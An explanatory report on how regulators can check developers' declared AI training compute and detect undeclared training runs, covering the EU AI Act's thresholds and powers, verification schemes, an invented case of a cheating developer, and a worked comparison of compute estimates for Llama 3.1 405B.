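# Checking declared AI training compute and finding undeclared training runs

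## What is declared, and the two ways a declaration can fail

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments have begun to use it to decide which models the law should cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. President Trump revoked the order, but the European Union, California and New York have since written thresholds into law. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. The developer supplies the compute figure, and few people outside the company can see how it was calculated. To enforce such a law, an authority therefore has to check whether the declared figure is true and whether anyone trained a large model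 without reporting it.

### Operations, chips and clusters

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a chip can do each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

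In a training run, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first phase, rather than later refinements such as fine-tuning. Developers have no agreed standard for what to count when they report training compute. Many published figures cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

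Running a finished model to answer a user's request is called inference. One answer takes far less compute than training did, but a popular model serves so many requests that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. The same chips can do both, which complicates checking because a building full of busy chips may be training a new model or serving customers.

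*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" to mean a high-end chip built for data centres and aimed at AI work. A cluster is a large group of these chips networked to work on one task, usually at a single site because communication over longer distances takes more time. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the roughly 800,000 Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 come to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications,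 and their actual performance can fall short of these in different ways.

At a realistic sustained rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, ten thousand H100s in a large training run do about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

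Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but that it could not rule out. The developers of several of these models had published so little that Epoch's researchers had to estimate training compute from test scores.

### Why lawmakers count operations

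Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for it. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve too, but less predictably and with occasional jumps. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Compute also depends on physical hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI chips come from a handful of suppliers and sit in large buildings that draw a great deal of power, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to control.

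The main objection to compute thresholds is that smaller models catch up. According to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take about a ninth of that two years later. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues reply that a threshold should pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, and that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model by another route if it turns out to be dangerous. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly describes thresholds as a useful first screen that regulators need to supplement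 with other tools.

That seems a fair answer on where to set the threshold. It is weaker on detection, because each efficiency gain also shrinks the cluster someone would need to hide.

### Under-reporting and undeclared runs

Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote their study on compute for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It is one of six studies from a pool of 15 outside experts, which the Centre ran with the EU AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025 to settle technical questions about the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The study's editors state that its recommendations are the authors' own and do not represent the Commission's position. Its chapter on verification surveys the options and the legal obstacles to each, without arguing for a particular regime.

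A developer can break the rules in two ways. The first is under-reporting, where the developer declares a run but understates its compute to avoid the duties that apply at the true figure. The second is an undeclared run, which the developer was required to report but didn't.

Under-reporting mainly helps developers whose true figure is just above a threshold. A developer that halves a true figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP gains nothing, because the reported figure is still above every current legal threshold. But one that halves 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP avoids the EU's presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that critics worry California's law has created a similarly sharp cutoff that will tempt companies to stay just below it. Staying below is legal, but the same cutoff also gives developers that exceed it a reason to report that they did not.

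The two failures require different evidence. An investigator who suspects under-reporting starts with a declared model, compute figure and dates, and probably a cluster. She can ask how many parameters the model has, how much data it was trained on, how many chips ran for how many days and how much electricity they drew, and check whether the answers are consistent. One solid contradiction may be enough to reopen the declaration.

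With an undeclared run, there is no claim to test. Someone may find proof by chance that a run happened, such as a leaked log or a witness. But to establish that none happened, an authority has to rule out every place where one could have, and its assurance is only as good as its list of places. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues therefore propose methods that start with the hardware: rules requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and a register of large clusters and their owners. For declared amounts, they propose comparing estimates made by different methods (a concordance check) and consulting cloud companies' records. A few methods could serve both purposes, including whistleblower protection and inference from a model's test scores.

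The checks also differ in timing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, auditing declared runs catches false declarations after the fact, while monitoring chip activity catches forbidden work as it happens.

### Four questions for a verifier

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, take the division one step further. Their subject is agreements between states, and they adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. (Heim is a co-author here too, and of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so the likeness between these schemes is no independent confirmation.) A "Prover" declares which large clusters it owns and what it did with them. A "Verifier" then has four things to establish:

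- **1.A:** the declared uses are accurate, meaning the Prover really did the training or inference it described;
- **1.B:** those uses have the properties that the rules require;
- **2.A:** all use of the known clusters is accounted for;
- **2.B:** there are no hidden clusters.

Three of these questions concern training compute. Under-reporting is a failure of 1.A. An undeclared run is a failure of 2.A if it took place in a known cluster, and of 2.B if it took place in a hidden one. Question 1.B covers matters such as whether a model passed a required safety test. Strictly speaking, it also covers comparing a compute figure with a threshold, but that is easy once the figure is known to be right.

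The split between 2.A and 2.B matters because a complete map of the world's data centres would not rule out undeclared training runs. A run above the EU threshold can go unnoticed at a known site because it can finish in less than two days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or one about every 31 hours if each used the whole site. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. Meta's Prometheus, the largest site Epoch AI had observed by May 2026, had about twice the computing power that Fairwater had at the time of Lee's calculation.

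Baker and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 95 per cent of unexplained use, but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a calculating cheat would build a hidden cluster and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The rule does not account for the cost of each kind of cheating, and a hidden cluster is expensive. It also does not cover a cheat who commits several small violations that add up to a large one.

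Their scheme covers only "large-scale" use, which they define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months, at the speed assumed above, perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold is therefore near the bottom of the range their methods are meant for, and the American thresholds lie further inside it.

Later researchers have used the labels to describe what a technique can do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the record. The proposal addresses 1.A and 2.A but does not cover hidden clusters.

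### An invented case

Northmoor, an imaginary developer, owns 20,000 H100s in one declared data centre. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day quarter. Northmoor spends 29 days training model A, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but declares only 8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. It then spends 43 days training model B, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and does not declare it. Experiments and inference fill the remaining 18 days. In a variant of this example, Northmoor trains B in a second, undeclared building.

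| Check | A's false figure | B in the declared cluster | B in the undeclared building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates of A's compute | Possibly, if the inputs are honest | No | No |
| Recomputing samples of A's training | Yes, given full records | No | No |
| Accounting for all chip-hours in the declared cluster | Yes, if A's hours are measured | Yes, if training and inference look different | No |
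| Mapping data centres | No | No | Shows a building, but not its use |
| Counting chips sold | No | No | Shows that chips are missing |
| A report from an insider | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first cell is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose Northmoor truthfully states A's size and the amount of training data. A regulator can then calculate that training A took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the declared amount. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of 2, and they treat a gap as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of 10. Northmoor's gap would therefore justify little more than a letter asking for an explanation. If Northmoor also understates the data so that the numbers agree, the regulator sees nothing wrong. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect outright fraud. Test scores would not help much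 either, because Epoch AI's compute estimates from scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, nearly as much as Northmoor's 2.5-fold understatement. B will have public test scores only if Northmoor releases it.

Chip-hours are harder to explain away. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have kept the cluster busy for less than 12 days, so Northmoor has to explain what its chips did for the other 78. It will probably say they ran inference, and the dispute then depends on whether measurements can distinguish training from inference, which can be tested. In the variant with the second building, B could exist even if every chip-hour in the first building were accounted for. The insider's row has a "yes" in every column, but each "yes" depends on a person who knows about the run and is willing to talk.

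### A regulator and a rival state

How useful this evidence is depends on who the verifier is. If Northmoor is a private company and the verifier is a regulator with legal powers, the regulator can demand the documents and punish lies in them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Northmoor's cloud company and its staff may be subject to the same courts. But around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to the figure Erben and colleagues cite, and the Commission would need foreign governments' help to obtain records there.

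Now suppose that Northmoor belongs to a government and that the verifier is a rival state. The rival cannot summon or fine anyone. The host government may control the power company and the courts, and it can punish an engineer who talks. It also has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from its machines, since the models on them are worth stealing. Baker and colleagues examine six approaches and single out national intelligence work as one that a state may be able to carry out alone. Monitoring devices on or beside the chips would need the other side's consent, and many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. An agreement can at least discourage refusal, as in nuclear inspections, where a state that will not cooperate invites the presumption that it is in breach. Consistent figures might satisfy a regulator who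 can fine the company that signed them, but they would give a rival state very little reason to believe that model B does not exist.

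## The EU AI Act: what must be declared and what the Commission can demand

A developer's duties under the AI Act increase at two levels of training compute. Above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission normally treats a model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, as a general-purpose AI model, and its developer must keep technical documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed under Article 51 to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

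The lower figure comes not from the Act but from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also explain how to count training compute. The guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission can also amend the higher figure, under Article 51. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because, they argued, the lower threshold catches too many older models. It was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the law consolidated to 27 July 2026.

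### A notice above the threshold, a file below it

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it. Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must record the compute and time used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption, along with other details listed in the Act's Annex XI. The developer has to hand over this record only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it.

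A developer that puts its model's training compute below 10^25 FLOP therefore sends the Commission nothing. Northmoor's false figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP for model A would stay in the company's own files until somebody asked to see it. The Commission can't at first tell this kind of under-reporting from an undeclared run, because it receives no notice in either case.

A developer who releases a model and its parameters for free under an open-source licence does not have to keep the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Near the compute threshold for systemic risk, whether a model is exempt depends on its training compute, which the documentation would help to check.

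Developers above the threshold also have some reason to understate their compute. When they notify the Commission, they can argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A developer that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have an easier case if it declared 1.5 × 10^25.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. The Commission does expect early notice from developers who plan to offer the finished model in the EU. But Northmoor could keep model B for internal research and argue that it owed no notice. If that argument held, B would not legally be an undeclared run, however large it was.

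### What counts as cumulative compute

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then go through particular cases:

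| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training each of several models whose parameters the developer merges | Yes |
| Training an existing model whose parameters serve as the starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
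| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the new model's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something | No |

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Developers of language models have begun to use similar methods.

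A developer might spend 4 × 10^24 FLOP having an older model write a private dataset, then 8 × 10^24 FLOP training a new model on it. Under the guidelines, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule in the same year. It would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state, but not computation used to generate a dataset that other models could reuse. Under this rule, the total is 8 × 10^24 and the developer does not have to notify. The developer could apparently get the same result under the guidelines by publishing the dataset, which would not change the model.

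Merging has the opposite effect. If a developer averages the parameters of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although Erben and colleagues point out that its capabilities do not grow in proportion.

Distillation is a larger loophole. A developer could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model that learned from it. The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the developer could truthfully put that total below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then have to rely on its separate power to designate a model based on its capabilities or impact.

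A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result, as a rule, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. (If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.) Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold, but it seems neither company has to notify the Commission, because the modifier stayed under a third and the original developer did none of the extra training. Erben and colleagues would have counted the original training and the modification together.

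### Honest error and under-reporting

The Commission lets a developer estimate compute by any method that, in the developer's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. An honest estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore belong to a model over the 10^25 threshold. For example, a report of 8 × 10^24 is compatible with a true value of 1.04 × 10^25. Northmoor's report falls outside this margin, because its true figure is two and a half times the reported one.

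The choice of method can matter more than the margin. In a sample of 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on the chips used and estimates based on the model's size and data differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted developers to report both and the regulator to use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets developers choose, so a developer close to the threshold can pick the method that gives the lower total.

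Disagreement over the definition is harder to deal with, because the calculations don't reveal whether a developer misread it sincerely. If the developer with the private dataset reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, an investigator would find a correct total 50 per cent higher, well outside the margin. The developer could reply that it had misread a non-binding guideline, and point to an expert study done for the Commission's own science service that would have left the dataset out. The guidelines expect developers to document their assumptions, and a note explaining what the company left out and why would be better evidence of good faith if it was written before training rather than after the Commission's letter arrived.

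### When a developer "knows"

The two-week notification period in Article 52 can start before training does, if it "becomes known" by then that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues looked for that moment at six points in a model's development.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer has by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | A design concept and the maximum compute available |
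| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | A rough model size, the amount of data and a preliminary plan |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and better compute estimates |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | A final configuration and reserved chips |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final figure |

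They chose the fourth because by then the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. A notice at the planning stage would be little more than a guess, and one at the end would come too late for a regulator who wanted to act before the model existed. The study gives different figures for how much warning this choice would provide. Its table lists days to two weeks, while its summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another.

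The Commission chose nearly the same point. It expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run starts, since they plan and reserve compute in advance, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold.

A developer with a large cluster could finish a training run well before the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. Microsoft's Fairwater site could complete a run of twice the threshold in about 31 hours, so a developer there could commit its chips, train the model and still have more than a week left. Only the requirement to notify "without delay" counts against waiting until the deadline.

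Erben and colleagues also listed five kinds of evidence that a developer would have at the moment of commitment and could send with its notice:

- the chips reserved for each phase of training, with their number and type, and possibly the network if they are at several sites;
- the expected efficiency, including utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that the run will achieve) and the number format;
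- the method behind the compute estimate and its assumptions, such as the model's design, the size of the dataset and the rate of hardware failures;
- the shortest and longest planned duration;
- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date.

With this information, an official could redo the calculation and check months later whether the run had gone to plan. The guidelines call for the total and a description of the approach. The Commission can request the rest, but by default it may not receive all the inputs used to calculate the total.

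### Continuous training

All six points depend on a training run having a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model indefinitely. For example, a company could release a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then add 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training every month. The total would pass 10^25 FLOP in the seventh month without the company making any single large decision to get there.

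The guidelines handle the counting of training compute fairly well. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including updates after release, as work on the same model, so a developer cannot reset the count by giving each month's version a new name. The Commission also expects a developer below the threshold to keep monitoring its total.

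The date on which a developer "knows" is much less certain. Erben and colleagues suggest it is when the developer commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period, but they do not specify the period. A company that approves its compute budget a year ahead would know at the outset, while one that approves it monthly could claim that it found out in the seventh month, so the same training could lead to notices half a year apart. The Commission's wording limits this somewhat, because a developer may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to pass the threshold. After several months of identical compute use, a developer would find it hard to deny that it could foresee this.

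The company might also have a legal defence, because Recital 111 refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and this model crossed the threshold after release. The guidelines count the later updates, but a court might not.

### Powers and fines

The Commission has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can request information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require changes or a recall (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Fines are limited to 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), developers also risk these fines if they answer an information request with half-truths.

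If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can on its own initiative designate the model as posing systemic risk, and can fine the developer. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk, even if the Commission designates it later, so concealment does not postpone them.

Article 91 is the most useful of the four for checking compute. An evaluation under Article 92 can establish what a finished model is able to do, but a model's abilities are only a rough guide to the number of operations used to train it. The Commission's list of powers does not include inspecting a data centre, and Erben and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Act allows access to cloud companies' records. The Commission can punish a false figure severely, but it would mostly have to detect it from documents the developer supplied.

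### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the enforcement powers took effect a year later, as originally planned. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 52*, as consolidated after those amendments, shows no change to the notification procedure. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline probably applies to most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above the threshold by about mid-2025.

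The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in these matters. More than 30 developers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. The Commission must therefore have some idea of which developers have such models, whether from notices or other sources. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not say which companies had received them.

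On 11 September a Commission spokesman, quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), called the Act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of this coverage mentions a dispute over training compute, a compute figure from a notice, a fine, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. Such a list would let outsiders notice a missing model, even if it gave no compute figures. The notices may well stay private, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

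In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about compute use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not publicly taken those steps.

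The unit in charge of the new powers had only 36 people just before they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the low end, the unit would have more staff than models, but at the high end each person would be responsible for about 56 models, in addition to any search for undeclared ones.

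## Llama 3.1 405B: several estimates of one training run

A regulator who has only a developer's own documents can still run a concordance check, which tests whether different estimates of the same training run agree. Few developers have published enough about a large run for outsiders to try this. Meta did in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical paper, describes the model's design, the amount of training data, the chips and the breakdowns during training. The chip-hours are in *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta's model card (the fact sheet a developer publishes with a model) for all three sizes of Llama 3.1.

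Meta put the run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold. The AI Act's duties for such models would not apply for another year, and Meta had no obvious reason to misstate the figure. The run is therefore a reasonable guide to how closely honest estimates agree.

### Counting from the model and its data

A language model processes text in tokens, which are pieces about three-quarters of a word long on average. The parameter method multiplies the operations needed for each token by the number of tokens:

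C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about 4 more: 2 to carry the error back to the previous layer and 2 to calculate how the parameter should change.

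Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches Meta's own figure so closely that Meta probably used the same formula.

The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones in the same text. Attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer. For a model with Llama's dimensions (126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide), it adds about 4 per cent to the compute per token in a text of 8,192 tokens, but about two-thirds in a text of 131,072. Meta used the shorter length for most of the run and longer texts for about 800 billion tokens, or 5 per cent of the total. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues accounts for this and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. That may be slightly high, because they appear to have counted all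 the long texts at full length, whereas Meta increased the length in six stages.

The chip maker NVIDIA has published instructions for testing how fast its chips can train this model, which give a count of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each sequence of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are divided into "experts" and use only some of them for each token. For those models, N must be the number of active parameters, which can be far smaller than the total in the model's name.

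### Counting from the chips

The hardware method starts with the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier step. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training usually reaches between 20 and 60 per cent.

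Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s at a time. The model card gives a total of 30.84 million chip-hours across all chips. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the format on which Meta based its utilisation figures. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of the run and the number of chips. At the 41 per cent it reported for 16,384 chips on texts of ordinary length, the total is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

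Some of those chip-hours may have been lost to interruptions. In one 54-day period, Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Meta says the run spent more than 90 per cent of elapsed time on useful training. If the 30.84 million chip-hours include the lost time, the estimate falls by up to a tenth, to as low as about 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

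| Method | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Parameters, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameters, with attention (Erben and colleagues) | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Parameters, using NVIDIA's count per sequence | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, if all chip-hours were productive | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, if a tenth of the chip-hours were lost | 4.05 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is less than 20 per cent above the lowest. The second and last rows match almost exactly, but this could be luck, since Meta does not specify whether its chip-hours include downtime or fine-tuning.

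Fine-tuning would add little to the total. Meta had its models generate 10 to 30 candidate answers to a prompt and kept the best, and under the European Commission's guidelines the discarded answers count too. But generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter. The model card mentions more than 25 million synthetic examples. Even if the largest model had generated 30 answers of 300 tokens for each of 25 million examples, it would have used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.5% of the run. The share can be much larger for models that learn to reason by generating many long answers. For those models, the parameter method needs a separate calculation for each phase of training, and it's easy to leave one out, by accident or on purpose. The hardware method includes everything that ran on the counted chips, but it can't separate work that counts towards the threshold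 from work that doesn't.

### The energy figure

A third method uses electricity consumption. An investigator can divide the energy a run consumed by the power each chip draws to get the chip-hours, then continue as in the hardware method. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make this estimate itself and compare it with the developer's two estimates.

Meta's model card lists power consumption and greenhouse gas emissions for each model, but these figures do not supply the necessary data because they are based on the chips' rated power rather than metered consumption. The power figure is 700 watts, the maximum rating of an H100, and Meta describes it as the chip's peak capacity, adjusted for the data centre's efficiency. The emissions come from the same calculation. They are about 290 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million chip-hours for all three models, from the 8-billion-parameter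 model to the largest, and such uniformity would be unlikely in metered readings.

In August 2024, the user mrchrisadams pointed out in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the link to Meta's methodology led to a paper that seemed to be about Google. He then found a fuller explanation in Meta's paper on the previous generation, Llama 2. Meta had also used the chips' rated power in that paper, and had warned that actual power use varies and that the calculation left out networking and cooling.

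At 700 watts per chip, 30.84 million chip-hours come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. An energy figure calculated this way can't be used to check the chip-hours, because dividing it by 700 watts gives 30.84 million again even if that number was false. The AI Act would apparently accept such a figure, since it lets developers record "known or estimated" energy consumption.

A metered energy figure would be more useful, although it would give a range rather than a single estimate. Suppose the power company had measured 40 gigawatt-hours for the machines in the run, and the investigator assumed that each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, drew 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts. She would get 27 to 36 million chip-hours and, at 41 per cent utilisation, 3.9 to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. She would also need to know what the meter covered. Meta's cluster had about 24,600 chips, and the run used at most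 two-thirds of them, so a meter for the whole cluster would have included energy used for other work.

### Three methods, one source

Meta's parameter and hardware estimates are also less independent than they look. Developers rarely measure utilisation by counting what the chips do. They measure how many tokens per second the cluster processes, multiply by the operations per token, and divide by the cluster's peak speed. NVIDIA's instructions define it in this way:

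utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels the number of chips and their peak speed, leaving operations per token × tokens per second × time. This is the parameter method again, with the token count calculated from throughput and time. The agreement between Meta's figures shows that its records of time and throughput are consistent with the 15.6 trillion tokens. It doesn't independently check the model's size, because both estimates use the same parameter count.

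An investigator can avoid the circularity by ignoring the developer's utilisation figure and using the general range of 20 to 60 per cent. For Llama, this gives 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The range is wide, but all of it is above the EU threshold, so the investigator could settle the legal question from the chip-hours alone if they were accurate.

Suppose a dishonest developer had trained the same model and wanted to declare less than 10^25 FLOP. It could not lie about the number of parameters, because anyone who downloads the model can count them, but it could report 3.7 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. That would lower the parameter estimate to 9.0 × 10^24. It would then report 6.2 million chip-hours at 41 per cent utilisation, which gives a hardware estimate of 9.1 × 10^24. It would also report 4.3 gigawatt-hours of energy use, calculated from those chip-hours at 700 watts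 per chip. All three methods would agree to within about 1 per cent, much more closely than they do with Meta's real figures.

Adding a fourth method would not help if the developer supplied its inputs too. Comparing estimates is a stronger check when an input comes from someone who would also have to lie for a false figure to pass, or who does not know what figure the developer needs.

| Input | Meta's figure | Who else could confirm it |
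|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Nobody outside Meta |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | A cloud company, if Meta had rented the chips |
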